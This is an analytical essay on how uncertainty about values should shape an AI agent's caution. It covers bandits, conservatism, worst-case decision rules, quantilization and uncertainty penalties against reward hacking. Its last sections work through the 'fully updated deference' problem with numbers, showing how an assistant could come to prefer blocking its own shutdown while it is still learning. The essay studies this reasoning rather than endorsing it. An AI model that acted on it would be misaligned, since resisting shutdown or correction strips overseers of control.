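Sometimes an agent can learn about an option only by trying it. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study this problem with a *contextual bandit*, a model of repeated choice in which an agent sees a situation, picks an action and learns the reward for that action only. Their agent has two actions. If it abstains, it earns 0 and learns nothing. If it commits, it follows a policy that works well in familiar situations, and it can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. Only gains are limited because a single action can be catastrophic but rarely does unlimited good. Liaw and Plaut also assume that similar situations have similar rewards, with the reward changing by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

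They measure performance by *regret*, the difference between the best possible total reward and the total the agent earns. An agent learns successfully if its average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

One of the paper's theorems shows that caution can be necessary. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 minus L times the distance from familiar situations, and the distances vary so widely that their average is infinite. An agent that commits in the first round without checking the distance then has infinite expected regret.

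Another theorem shows that caution can be useless. Suppose every situation the agent will ever meet is at distance T, and committing either always earns 1 or always earns 1 − LT, with equal probability. An agent that ever commits has expected regret of at least (LT − 1)/2, because the payoff may be 1 − LT, while one that never commits has expected regret of T/2, because it may be missing a payoff of 1 each time. Regret grows in proportion to T either way, because the agent has no familiar case from which to learn safely.

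When at least some situations are familiar, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm can do better. It draws a trusted region around the familiar situations and divides it into cells. The region's radius is ln T, where T is the number of rounds, so it is about 14 for a million rounds and 16 for ten million. The algorithm commits in each cell until committing there proves harmful, and it always abstains outside the region. Average regret shrinks to zero for any fixed distribution of situations, although very slowly if the situations vary in many ways.

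This supports a city trying measures slightly beyond what it knows and leaving X alone. But the result is a guarantee against the worst reward function that fits the assumptions, not a calculation of expected utility. The algorithm also has to know L, the limit on how fast things can get worse with distance, which is one of the main unknowns for extreme outcomes.

### Inherited practice as evidence

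Political conservatives have made a similar case for caution since the French Revolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the most distinctive form of self-conscious conservatism with scepticism about the use of reason in politics. Edmund Burke, the Revolution's best-known critic, found a "latent wisdom" in old institutions. On the reading of Bushnell (2022), in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, institutions store what a society has learned from experience, including practical knowledge that helps people to manage situations without following an explicit theory. In the twentieth century, the philosopher Michael Oakeshott argued that such knowledge exists only in practice and can't be turned into a set of rules. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that customs and prices carry knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no planner could collect. (Hayek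 nevertheless wrote an essay explaining why he was not a conservative.)

In the running example, this implies that people have in effect been measuring the household's value for many generations, so its noise variance is low even if nobody can explain why households work. The argument is weaker for practices that survived because they benefited powerful people.

Even where this argument succeeds, it shows only that people know more about the present than about a reform. In a discussion published by the Liberty Fund (2020), one contributor imagines a radical replying that people who know so little may also be underestimating the reform or overestimating the status quo. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, accepts that uncertainty alone does not justify caution, since someone who is unsure about a policy may reasonably try it. O'Hara therefore combines two principles. The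 knowledge principle holds that data and theories about society are highly uncertain. The change principle adds that people typically undervalue the current state of society, so innovators should bear the burden of proof and changes should ideally be small, reversible and carefully evaluated.

This argument depends mainly on the claim that people undervalue the present. O'Hara supports it with Burke's remark that "Criticism is almost baffled in discovering the defects of what has not existed." If that is right, the errors in scores for extreme plans don't average out to zero. If such scores are 15 units too high on average, the assistant should subtract 15 from X's score before shrinking it, which would leave X worth 1.5. Burke's remark is plausible for revolutionaries comparing a real society with an imagined one. But research on status quo bias suggests that many people overvalue the present,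 so designers would need evidence about the people whose judgements they use.

O'Hara also discusses a test by the political theorist Martin Beckstein that closely matches the difference between the two accounts. Beckstein asks whether cautious people resist change just as much once they are no longer uncertain. If they do, they must value the status quo itself. O'Hara replies that nobody can run this test, because uncertainty about society never ends, and proposes looking at places where the present is terrible, such as Syria in 2016. People whose caution comes from doubt may welcome change there, because they have less to lose. That seems true, but an agent built on the value account would also accept an unfamiliar future if the present were bad enough. And if the uncertainty really is permanent, caution based on doubt will be hard to distinguish in practice from attachment to the present.

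Brennan and Hamlin (2004), in *Analytic Conservatism*, try to formally justify a bias in favour of the status quo. According to Taylor (2013), in *Analytic radicalism*, their argument depends on concave value functions, meaning ones with diminishing returns. Suppose a society's value is the square root of the amount of goods it has. It now has 100, for a value of 10. A reform would leave it with either 64 or 144, with equal probability. The expected amount of goods would rise to 104, but the expected value would still be (8 + 12)/2 = 10, so the reform would be no better than the status quo.

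The argument favours any safe option over a risky one with the same average outcome. This isn't a general case for the status quo, which could be riskier than a new option. The argument also assumes that the value function is known exactly and only the outcome is in doubt, so it doesn't concern unreliable estimates of value. It does resemble the humility account in that a perfect forecast would remove the caution.

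Its conclusion also depends on the shape of the value function. *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind* (O'Hara, 2014) summarises Brennan and Hamlin's view that, for idealists, value falls steeply as society departs from the ideal, so an imperfect present seems hardly worth protecting, while for conservatives it falls gently. Taylor shows that the conclusion can reverse when people can leave a jurisdiction that declines. If anyone hurt by the reform could move somewhere worth 9, the average value would be (9 + 12)/2, or 10.5, and the reform would be the better choice. *Analytic conservatism and analytic radicalism* (Brooks, 2015) identifies assumptions that both arguments leave implicit. Brennan and Hamlin's later *Practical conservatism* defends the status quo differently, based on the role of conventions in political life.

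### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

So far we have assumed that the assistant's probabilities are correct. The *AISC team report* shows that an agent with ideal beliefs gets, on average, exactly the value it expects from the option it picks. Demski objects that nobody can give an agent such beliefs, and that hard optimization will exploit any errors in the beliefs it does have.

Suppose every extreme plan is worth nothing, but the assistant still uses a prior variance of 100 and a noise variance of 900. If it scores 100 extreme plans, the best score will average about 75. It shrinks that to 7.5 and stays with F, which is worth 8. If it scores 1,000 plans, the best score will average about 97, which it shrinks to 9.7, so it adopts a worthless plan. The prior is equally wrong in both cases, but it leads to a bad choice only when the assistant searches more plans.

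Demski's partial remedy is *calibration*, which means correcting estimates against their track record. If options with scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, the agent should lower such scores. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee this correction when the prior is wrong. But calibration needs a track record, and Demski accepts that it offers little protection for extreme values that the agent has rarely met. The AI Safety Camp group considered giving the agent beliefs about how accurate its own beliefs are, but suspected that those beliefs would have the same problem.

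The agent's hypotheses may also not include the truth. Demski argued that the world is too complicated for any list an agent could write down, and that the agent's beliefs may never settle without a true hypothesis. Armstrong replied that a designer can define people's values as the output of a procedure that turns observations into preferences. A large enough list then contains the correct hypothesis by definition. He added that the agent needn't foresee every future problem if it has meta-preferences that let it recognize a problem when it arises. Demski still expected a more robust design to come from assuming that no hypothesis is exactly true, partly because people may not have an exact utility function. Armstrong's definition also leaves open whether people would accept what the procedure produces.

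Later that year, Armstrong listed conditions under which hard optimization should be fairly safe. The most difficult to meet, in his judgment, is that the ideal reward function is among the candidates and isn't unfairly penalized. If that function is complicated, agents that favour simple hypotheses will tend to give it too little probability.

Demski's remaining objection is that other hypotheses can outweigh a correct one. Suppose X is worth −40 under the true hypothesis, which has a probability of 30%, and 50 under another hypothesis, which has a probability of 70%. F is worth 10 under both. The average value of X is then 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 40, or 23, so the assistant picks X. Demski roughly estimated that a hypothesis needs more than half the probability to be guaranteed any consideration. Armstrong answered that this is correct only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If X lacks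 a key ingredient and is therefore worth −120 under the true hypothesis, its average value falls to −1 and the assistant picks F.

Demski suggested that hypotheses learned from the same data will often agree, but they agree mostly about familiar plans. They differ more about extreme plans, and a search for the plan with the highest average score is likely to end up at one of those. Demski mentioned multiplying the hypotheses' scores together, each raised to the power of that hypothesis's probability, so that a plan scoring zero under any hypothesis would have a combined score of zero. That would no longer be expected-utility maximization, and Demski thought it probably had other problems.

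One commenter proposed that a well-calibrated AI should assume an unfamiliar plan is about as good as the average unfamiliar plan until it has a lot of evidence to the contrary. This is shrinkage again, and it works only if the AI knows how noisy its scores are. The assistant would choose X if it believed the noise variance for X was below 275 instead of 900, and it has no earlier plans of that kind to check the number against.

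## Worst-case rules as a third source of caution

Suppose again that Option X is equally likely to be worth 60 or nothing, while Option F is certain to be worth 10. An assistant that maximizes expected utility picks X because its average is 30. But an assistant whose decision rule counts uncertainty itself against an option could refuse X, even if it doesn't value familiarity or expect extreme plans to turn out badly.

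A *worst-case rule* ranks options by their lowest plausible value instead of their average. In its strict form, *maximin*, the agent picks the option whose lowest value across all plausible value hypotheses is highest. The lowest value of X is 0, so the agent picks F, even if the chance that X is worthless is tiny.

Maximin's choice also depends on the zero point of each hypothesis's value scale, which few designers would want. Adding 100 to the value of both plans under the hypothesis on which X is worthless leaves the gap between them unchanged, so expected utility still favours X by 20 units. But the lowest values become 10 for F and 60 for X, so maximin switches to X.

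A milder rule uses a *lower confidence bound*, which is the mean minus k standard deviations. X has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 30, so its bound is 30 − 30k, which falls below 10 when k is above two thirds. Unlike maximin, this rule depends on how likely the bad case is.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed another cautious rule, *quantilization*, for agents whose utility function leaves out some of what people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from an ordinary range of actions, such as the plans human planners propose, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

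If q is 0.1, the quantilizer is at most ten times as likely to pick any given plan as the planners were to propose it. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 resembles X and would do 200 units of harm that the score leaves out. Picking a proposal at random has an expected harm of 0.2 units. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 2, while an assistant that always picks the top-scoring proposal could do the full 200. *When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that quantilizing gets the highest expected score possible under a given limit on how much more likely any action can become. The guarantee is useful only if ordinary practice is fairly safe on average.

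### How much an agent doubts and how much it minds doubt

Economists have a model that separates an agent's uncertainty from its dislike of uncertainty. It grew out of a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities supports both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

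Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, represent such choices with two averages, one inside the other:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

Here f is a bet, u is an ordinary utility function, and π is one candidate set of probabilities for the outcomes. The weights μ give the decision maker's confidence in each candidate, so they describe doubt about which one is right, and the function φ describes the decision maker's attitude to that doubt. If φ is a straight line, the decision maker maximizes expected utility. If φ has diminishing returns, the decision maker dislikes bets whose expected utility varies across candidates.

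The same idea works for an agent that is unsure about values, with value hypotheses in place of candidate probabilities. If the agent's aversion to doubt is constant, with strength α, an option *x* is worth

−(1/α)·ln[p₁e^(−αU₁(*x*)) + … + pₙe^(−αUₙ(*x*))]

This is the smooth minimum from the value account, applied to hypotheses instead of goods. The table shows how the value of X changes as the assistant becomes more confident in the good hypothesis.

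| Probability that X is worth 60 | Average | Smooth rule (α = 0.1) | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 90% | 54 | 22.8 | 0 |
| 99% | 59.4 | 43.9 | 0 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Under the smooth rule, the assistant prefers F at 50% and X at 90%. Since α is 0.1 in every row, only its doubt has changed. Learning about X gives it no reason to lower α, so it would be just as averse to doubt about the next strange plan.

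Maximin makes it difficult to separate an agent's information from its aversion to doubt. As Klibanoff and colleagues point out, a larger set of candidates could reflect poorer information, a stronger aversion to doubt, or both. The economist Larry Epstein later used thought experiments to challenge the separation in their own model, and *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that the model handles them without difficulty. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, study the special case in which the decision maker believes data can reveal the true probabilities. If no evidence can settle what people value, as Steiner argues, an agent's aversion to doubt could affect its choices forever.

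People's attitudes to ambiguity seem to change somewhat with experience. In *The effect of learning on ambiguity attitudes* (2018), subjects priced options on newly listed stocks. They moved closer to expected utility as they received more information, but still deviated from it substantially when they had the most. Another study's title, *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion*, states a similar result. By contrast, *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* models learners whose ambiguity increases as they observe more data.

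The smooth formula has also appeared in research on language models. Developers often train these models against a *reward model*, a network that predicts how much people will like an answer. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) replace the reward model's single score with a probability distribution. They then imagine an adversary who can shift that distribution towards low rewards, but incurs a penalty for moving it away from the original. The formula above gives the worst case, with the penalty parameter β equal to 1/α.

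A common shortcut instead uses the mean minus variance/(2β). This is exact for a normal distribution but can be badly wrong for others. With β = 10, it gives X a value of 30 − 900/20 = −15, even though X is at least zero under every hypothesis.

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the opposite sign by treating the choice of an answer as Bayesian inference. With β = 10, this formula raises X from 30 to 53.1. The assistant's uncertainty is the same in both calculations, so the caution comes from assuming an adversary, and designers need some reason to assume one.

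### Whether a better prior could replace the rule

Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that designers don't need worst-case rules, because anyone who recommends one should be able to say what would go wrong without it. Designers can then ask how bad that problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it, and put the answers into the agent's value hypotheses. The agent can still maximize expected utility, weighing the danger against other gains.

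Maximin can't make such trade-offs. Suppose the city lacks privacy, and the assistant thinks there is a 1% chance that nothing else in life counts without it. The residents' other goods are worth 1,000, but if privacy is essential, the city's value is 0 however good everything else is. A proposed reform would cut the other goods to 1, with a one-in-a-billion chance of restoring privacy. This raises the lowest expected value from zero to one billionth, so a maximin agent accepts. An expected-utility maximizer refuses, because the average would fall from 990 to about 1. Armstrong argues that there is no limit to what the maximin agent would give up for a tiny chance of repairing one variable.

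In another of Armstrong's examples, only one of a trillion trillion variables is bad if it goes negative, but the agent doesn't know which one. An agent following maximin treats each variable as if it were the one that matters.

A designer could avoid these results by choosing the hypotheses for maximin more carefully, with sensible trade-offs built into each. Armstrong replies that this is most of the work of building a good average. If each hypothesis gives a plan a definite value, the smooth rule, which applies φ and then averages, is equivalent to replacing each hypothesis U with φ(U) and maximizing expected utility. The assistant makes the same choices either way, but after the replacement its caution looks like diminishing returns in what people value.

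Armstrong calls the general argument "not fully proven" and admits a practical exception. People may be too clever when they try to list all their preferences and biases, in which case a crude minimum could be safer than an elaborate average. This exception is serious because Demski's main worry was that nobody can give an agent accurate beliefs. The argument shows where designers should put a good reason for caution if they can express it in numbers, but it is less useful for a danger they can't describe.

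A commenter raised a different problem, in which an opponent chooses the facts that the decision depends on. Suppose an enemy can mine one of two roads, half of all mines are duds, and a driver must take one of the roads. If the driver works out a single best road and the enemy can follow the same reasoning, the enemy mines that road and the chance of an explosion is 50%. If the driver tosses a coin, the chance is 25% wherever the mine is. The driver arrives at the coin toss by considering the worst mine placement for each way of choosing a road.

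A Bayesian driver could try to copy this by believing that the enemy is equally likely to mine either road. But then both roads look equally good, and the driver has no reason to toss the coin instead of always turning left. So the counterexample seems to work, at least against an opponent who can predict the driver. It is less relevant to the city, because nobody chose the residents' values to defeat the assistant. It would apply if a company selling simulations could predict how the assistant uses ratings and flood the assistant with favourable ones.

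### Subtracting more when there are more options

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, defends lower confidence bounds as a remedy for the optimizer's curse. If an agent compares 40 similar options, and its estimates of their utility have independent, normally distributed errors, probably one of the estimates will be too high by two standard deviations or more. Dearnaley therefore recommends subtracting two standard deviations from every estimate when there are 40 options, and five when there are 200,000. (By the same reasoning, the second figure should be about 4.4.)

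The penalty often depends on fewer options than the full list contains. Options that are far behind can't win through a plausible error, so the agent should count only those that could still win, recalculate the penalty and repeat. Options that share a source of error also count for less. Dearnaley agrees that no special penalty is needed when an agent is only deciding whether to accept or reject a single bet.

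An ideal Bayesian agent wouldn't need the penalty for long lists either, because its estimate for the option it picks is already right on average. In the earlier shrinkage example, a score of 100 for X would give a posterior mean of 10, against 8 for F, with posterior standard deviations of about 9.5 and 4.5. If the assistant subtracts two standard deviations from each mean, X falls to −9.0 and F to −0.9, so it picks F and gets 2 units less on average than it would from X.

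Dearnaley's argument concerns agents that lack the computing power to consider every hypothesis and so make errors in their own calculations. The penalty can help such agents. In the earlier example of 1,000 worthless extreme plans, the best score averaged about 97, and an assistant with the wrong prior adopted that plan. Dearnaley suggests a penalty of five standard deviations as a rule of thumb. Subtracting that from the raw scores would put the best extreme plan at −53 and F at −15, so the assistant would keep F.

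The drawback of this protection is that an extreme plan with a single score would need more than 135 to win. But 36 independent scores would reduce X's typical error from 30 to 5, the same as F's, and the rule would then treat X and F alike. Dearnaley sees this as an advantage over a fixed penalty on unfamiliar options, because it gives the agent a reason to find a safe way to investigate them.

But limited computation doesn't make this rule necessary. An agent that knows how large its calculation errors are could treat its results as noisy scores and shrink them. Subtracting several standard deviations makes more sense when the agent has little idea what such plans are usually worth, as with the assistant and X.

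Dearnaley also suggests that people, and probably most vertebrates, do something like this by instinct. People rarely try wild schemes whose results they can't judge, and they tend to assume that unknown results are bad. If so, the residents might refuse X out of habitual caution, not because they value familiarity or have a considered belief about what X is worth. The evidence is mixed. The subjects who priced stock options showed little aversion to ambiguity, and they departed from expected utility mainly by responding too weakly to differences in likelihood. But pricing a stock option is very different from deciding whether to dissolve one's household.

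### Penalties on uncertainty in practice

Researchers have tested such penalties mostly as a defence against *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained agents to find a goal on a 10 × 10 grid. The goal pays 10 points. Three trap squares pay 4 points a visit, although the true objective penalizes them. The cautious agent keeps five separate value estimates and also receives ratings from three simulated annotators. It scores each action as

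average estimate / (1 + disagreement among estimates + disagreement among annotators)

Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average and the cautious agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. The standard agent's average reward was 165.87 and the cautious agent's was 1.23, largely because the standard agent got most of its points from traps.

Avoiding traps is easier than doing the task. On a smaller grid, the cautious agent's true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard agent. An agent loses 0.1 points per move and an episode lasts at most 40 moves, so one that wandered until time ran out would also get −4.0. The cautious agent's score is therefore hard to reconcile with Singha's statement that it eventually learns to reach the goal.

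Most of the reduction in trap visits came from penalizing disagreement. Measuring disagreement among the value estimates and among the annotators, without penalizing it, reduced visits only from 16.2 to 13.5. Penalizing only the disagreement among value estimates reduced them to 4, penalizing only the disagreement among annotators reduced them to 9, and penalizing both reduced them to about zero. But one of the simulated annotators gave ratings that were five times as noisy on traps as elsewhere, so disagreement marked the traps by design. Real annotators might all be fooled by a trap in the same way, and then they wouldn't disagree about it.

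*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports a more realistic test, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks the best. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when N reached 512, as the reward model picked stranger answers. The researchers trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and used its prediction error to measure how unfamiliar an answer was. When they subtracted a multiple of that error from the reward, accuracy at N = 512 rose to 81.1%.

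On a much harder set of reasoning tasks, the reward model alone scored 1.7% at N = 512, and adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar answer scored 22.1%. The penalized score, which is the reward minus a multiple of unfamiliarity, has the same form as the distance penalty on the value account. But a correct answer is worth no less for being unusual, so such a penalty in a system doesn't show that its designers think people value familiarity.

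Caution can also make performance much worse. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms from comparisons between pairs of movements. During training, the planner adds a bonus for uncertainty so that the robot explores. In one experiment, they reversed the bonus at test time, so that the planner avoided movements with high uncertainty.

| Task | Success with standard testing | Success with cautious testing |
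|---|---|---|
| Press a coffee-machine button | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Open a tap | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| Sweep an object into a target | 36.4% | 6.4% |
| Open a drawer | 77.7% | 30.8% |

The difference for the tap is well within the large variation between runs. The comparisons also came from the true reward, so the task contained no deliberate trap for a cautious planner to avoid. Nabail and colleagues suspect that their uncertainty estimates are useful for exploration but are not a reliable sign of risk. In that case, the cautious planner was rejecting good movements because the robot had more to learn about them.

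## What happens as evidence accumulates

Suppose the city keeps evaluating Option X. It asks one new panel of residents after another to study the plan and score it, and the scores average 30. It doesn't measure Option F again. If the panels make independent errors, averaging n scores divides the noise variance by n. With the earlier prior (mean 0, variance 100) and a noise variance of 900 for each score, the shrinkage formula gives

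X = [100/(100 + 900/n)] × 30 = 30n/(n + 9)

On the humility account, X is therefore worth 3 after one score, 7.5 after three and 9.2 after four. F is still worth 8, so the assistant switches to X after the fourth score. On the value account, X stays at 30 − 25 = 5 however many scores arrive. The assistant already believed the plan would deliver the promised results, and the extra scores only confirm this.

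A bigger promise has a different effect from better evidence. The table shows how high the average score must be before each assistant prefers X to F.

| Number of scores for X | Worth of X on the humility account if they average 30 | Average needed on the humility account | Average needed on the value account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | above 80 | above 33 |
| 2 | 5.5 | above 44 | above 33 |
| 3 | 7.5 | above 32 | above 33 |
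| 4 | 9.2 | above 26 | above 33 |
| 36 | 24 | above 10 | above 33 |

Neither account is more cautious in general. If a developer adds more attractive simulations to X and gets a single score of 40, the assistant built on the value account rates X at 15 and switches to it, while the assistant built on the humility account rates X at 4 and keeps F. If the developer instead changes nothing and repeats the survey three times, the humility assistant switches to X and the value assistant keeps F. Designers who ran only one of these tests could easily misjudge which assistant was safer.

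An assistant might also be unsure which account is right. If it gives each a 50% probability and also shrinks the scores, it subtracts half of each unfamiliarity penalty. F is then worth 8 − 1 = 7 and X is worth 30n/(n + 9) − 12.5, so the assistant switches to X at the seventeenth score. The scores don't change the 50% probabilities, because both accounts predict the same scores.

A humble assistant need not expect to end up choosing X. After the first score, it estimates X's value at 3, and its best forecast of its later estimate is also 3. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, states the general rule that the expected change in a Bayesian's belief is zero. If the assistant could foresee a rise, it should already have raised its estimate. It assigns only about a 9% chance to the next three scores averaging 30 or more, and about a 30% chance to X really being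 worth more than 8.

The assistant can predict that it will become less uncertain. Whatever the scores are, the standard deviation of its estimate falls from 9.5 after one score to 8.3 after four and 2.9 after a hundred. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that a Bayesian's expected movement in beliefs, measured by squared changes, equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. On the humility account, evidence gradually removes the doubt, but it may do so by showing that X is worthless.

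The residents' own caution would probably fade at a different rate. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 strengths about which of two possibilities was true. People treated very weak signals as if they were about twice as strong, but reacted too little to signals that were right at least two thirds of the time and to the number of signals. Residents might therefore make too much of one noisy score for X and too little of a long series, and so still oppose X after the assistant has switched.

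### A worst-case rule that relaxes

The smooth worst-case rule in the previous section kept the agent's aversion to doubt constant. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, instead tie caution to how much the agent has left to learn. In their framework, called RATTL, the agent holds a belief b about which type of environment it is in. It averages the predictions of the types and then imagines an adversary who can shift the resulting probabilities towards bad outcomes. The adversary has a limited budget:

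budget = β × H(b), where H(b) = −[b₁ ln b₁ + … + bₙ ln bₙ]

H(b) is the *entropy* of the belief. It is zero when the agent is certain and about 0.69 when the agent is evenly split between two types. The adversary uses the budget to move probability from one outcome to another, and moving it to a more distant outcome uses up more of the budget. As the agent learns, the budget shrinks and the agent comes closer to maximizing expected reward.

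In the paper's example, an agent has to cross a bridge. It loses 1 point for sprinting, 20 for crawling and 1,000 for falling, and earns 100 for reaching the far side. Crawling always gets it across, while sprinting gets it across if the conditions are benign and makes it fall if they are hostile. With β set to 1, the agent rates the actions as follows.

| Confidence that conditions are benign | Sprint | Crawl | Choice |
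|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1,001 | −682 | Crawl |
| 85% | −531 | −385 | Crawl |
| 99% | 26 | 18 | Sprint |

The agent switches from crawling to sprinting when p, the probability of benign conditions, reaches 1081/1100, or about 98.3%. An ordinary expected-reward maximizer would switch at the same point, because sprinting's expected reward, −1 + 100p − 1000(1 − p), then equals the 80 points from crawling. Ganguly and Křetínský note that the threshold doesn't depend on β. The adversary lowers both ratings by the same amount near the threshold, so all the caution comes from the 1,000-point fall, as with the driver at the blind corner. At 50%, the adversary even makes crawling look terrible, although crawling earns 80 points under both types.

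If the adversary couldn't interfere with crawling, the shrinking budget would affect the choice. The agent would wait until it was about 99.8% confident before sprinting, and the worst-case rule would cause the extra wait.

Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the agent's value approaches what it could achieve with full knowledge, provided that the types differ somewhere and the agent keeps visiting situations that reveal the difference. The bridge example shows that the second condition can be hard to meet. Crawling succeeds under both types, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart. An agent that starts at 50% and learns only from its own crossings will crawl forever. The city has the same problem, since another year under F gives the assistant little evidence about X. The extra scores have to come from another source, such as volunteers who try the simulations for a while.

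### Fully updated deference

Doubt can also affect an agent's *deference*, the AI safety term for letting people overrule it or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as an "off-switch game". *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that an agent unsure of its objective has an incentive to keep its off switch working if it treats people's decisions as evidence about that objective. If a person presses the switch, the agent can infer that carrying on was probably a bad idea.

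Researchers at MIRI objected that this deference runs out, and they named the difficulty the *problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose the assistant has three equally likely hypotheses about what the residents value, and each calls for a different plan. The right plan is worth 100 if the assistant carries it out, and a wrong one is worth nothing. Its options are worth

- 33 if it carries out its best guess
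- 40 if it carries out a compromise between the three plans
- 60 if it lets the residents switch it off and pursue what they want, less efficiently, by themselves.

So far, the assistant should defer. But it could also stay switched on, watch the residents until it knows which hypothesis is true, and then carry out the right plan. If watching reduces the value by 5 units, this option is worth 95, so the assistant now prefers to keep control. It expects to lose 35 units if the residents switch it off before it has finished learning, which gives it a reason to stop them while it is still unsure.

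This argument only requires the assistant to expect that it will become confident in one of the hypotheses, and Augenblick and Rabin's result implies that an agent with more to learn should expect that. The assistant doesn't need to know which hypothesis it will be, and by the martingale rule it can't predict which way its beliefs will move.

If designers try to avoid the problem by making the assistant believe that it can't learn anything from watching the residents, they also give it much less reason to hand over control. Handing over control was attractive only because the residents' actions would reflect their values, and the assistant can learn from actions that do.

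One commenter thought the argument undervalues shutdown, because people would use AI again afterward, quite possibly a repaired version of the same system. If that raised the value of deferring from 60 to 97, the assistant would let the residents switch it off. This correction to the numbers is fair, but it helps only when the assistant expects the repaired version to serve the residents better than the assistant would.

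The same reasoning applies to caution about X. After one score, the humble assistant prefers F by 8 to 3, but it still has a reason to oppose a permanent ban on X, because there is a 30% chance that X is worth more than F. If the assistant expects to learn X's exact worth without losing any value in the process, and can then choose the better plan, the expected value of its choice is about 9.8. A ban would reduce this to 8, so the assistant's reason to oppose it is worth 1.8 units, even though it currently rejects X. An assistant on the value account that is sure X is worth 5 has no such reason.

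### Three replies

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov replied that fully updated deference isn't a strong argument against making an agent uncertain about values. The assistant resists shutdown because it expects to do better than the residents under every hypothesis. If its probabilities are accurate and its hypotheses include the residents' true values, it is right, and the residents would be worse off if they switched it off. If its hypotheses don't include those values, the problem is its prior. Vendrov accepted that developers may select AI systems more for effective action than for true beliefs, which would make bad beliefs more likely, but he considered that a separate problem.

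The same reasoning applies to caution. If X is worth 30 and the scores are sound, an assistant that keeps refusing X leaves the residents 22 units worse off. But the residents want to be able to stop the assistant mainly because they can't check whether its prior is sound. Vendrov's reply depends on the prior being sound, so it doesn't cover the case in which they would most need the off switch.

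Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar point in a comment on Vendrov's essay. Many researchers expect that the prior will be wrong or that the available data won't determine people's values. They hope that an agent that accepts correction would be safe even without a complete solution to the problem of learning values. The argument about deference shows that uncertainty alone can't provide that safety. In support of this concern, *The Veto Variable* cites Ryan Carey's result that an agent with a wrong prior about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within a framework designed to make it defer.

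Christiano saw some reason for optimism if an agent is still far from absorbing all the evidence. He described Stuart Russell as hoping that cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that the best available prior would always be good enough, and he found this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap. In the running example, however, four scores are enough for the assistant to give up its caution about X. If those scores are misleading, it will make the mistake long before it has fully updated.

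Another commenter asked why designers would put an untested prior into a powerful agent at all. They could first let a system learn people's preferences, then inspect the result. Some of the danger would then arise while people can still act on what they find, although the preferences that matter only in extreme outcomes are the hardest to inspect.

Dearnaley gave a different reply in the comments on Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Gillen had objected that an agent that accepts correction only because it is unsure will stop accepting it after enough updates. Dearnaley called this "simply untrue", because a Bayesian never stops updating. People are nearly certain that the sun will rise in the east, but a few failed sunrises would change their minds. Whatever evidence made a Bayesian confident, equally strong opposing evidence will undo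 that confidence.

This is correct, but later corrections have less and less effect. After four scores that average 30, a single score of −30 would lower X to 6.4, and the assistant would go back to F. After a hundred scores with the same average, it would take 57 scores of −30 to make the assistant go back. If the city dissolved its households after the fourth score, the assistant could change its mind but not restore them.

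The martingale rule doesn't imply Dearnaley's other claim, that even a highly confident Bayesian has a 50% chance that its next update will be a drop. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a plan is safe, and it runs a test that a safe plan always passes and an unsafe plan passes half the time. A pass raises its confidence to about 99.5%, and a failure lowers it to zero. The expected change is zero, but the chance of a drop is only 0.5%. Updating never has to end, but a highly confident agent can expect that most of it is over. By Augenblick and colleagues' measure, an agent at 50% can expect its squared changes in confidence to add up to at most 0.25 over its whole future, while an agent at 99% can expect at most 0.0099.

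Dearnaley's best suggestion is that an agent should suspect it has missed a hypothesis, and look for new ones, when people produce evidence it had considered a one-in-a-billion coincidence. For instance, they might be plainly terrified of what it is doing. This would be a good habit to build in, but Bayes' rule doesn't provide it, because the rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses an agent already has.

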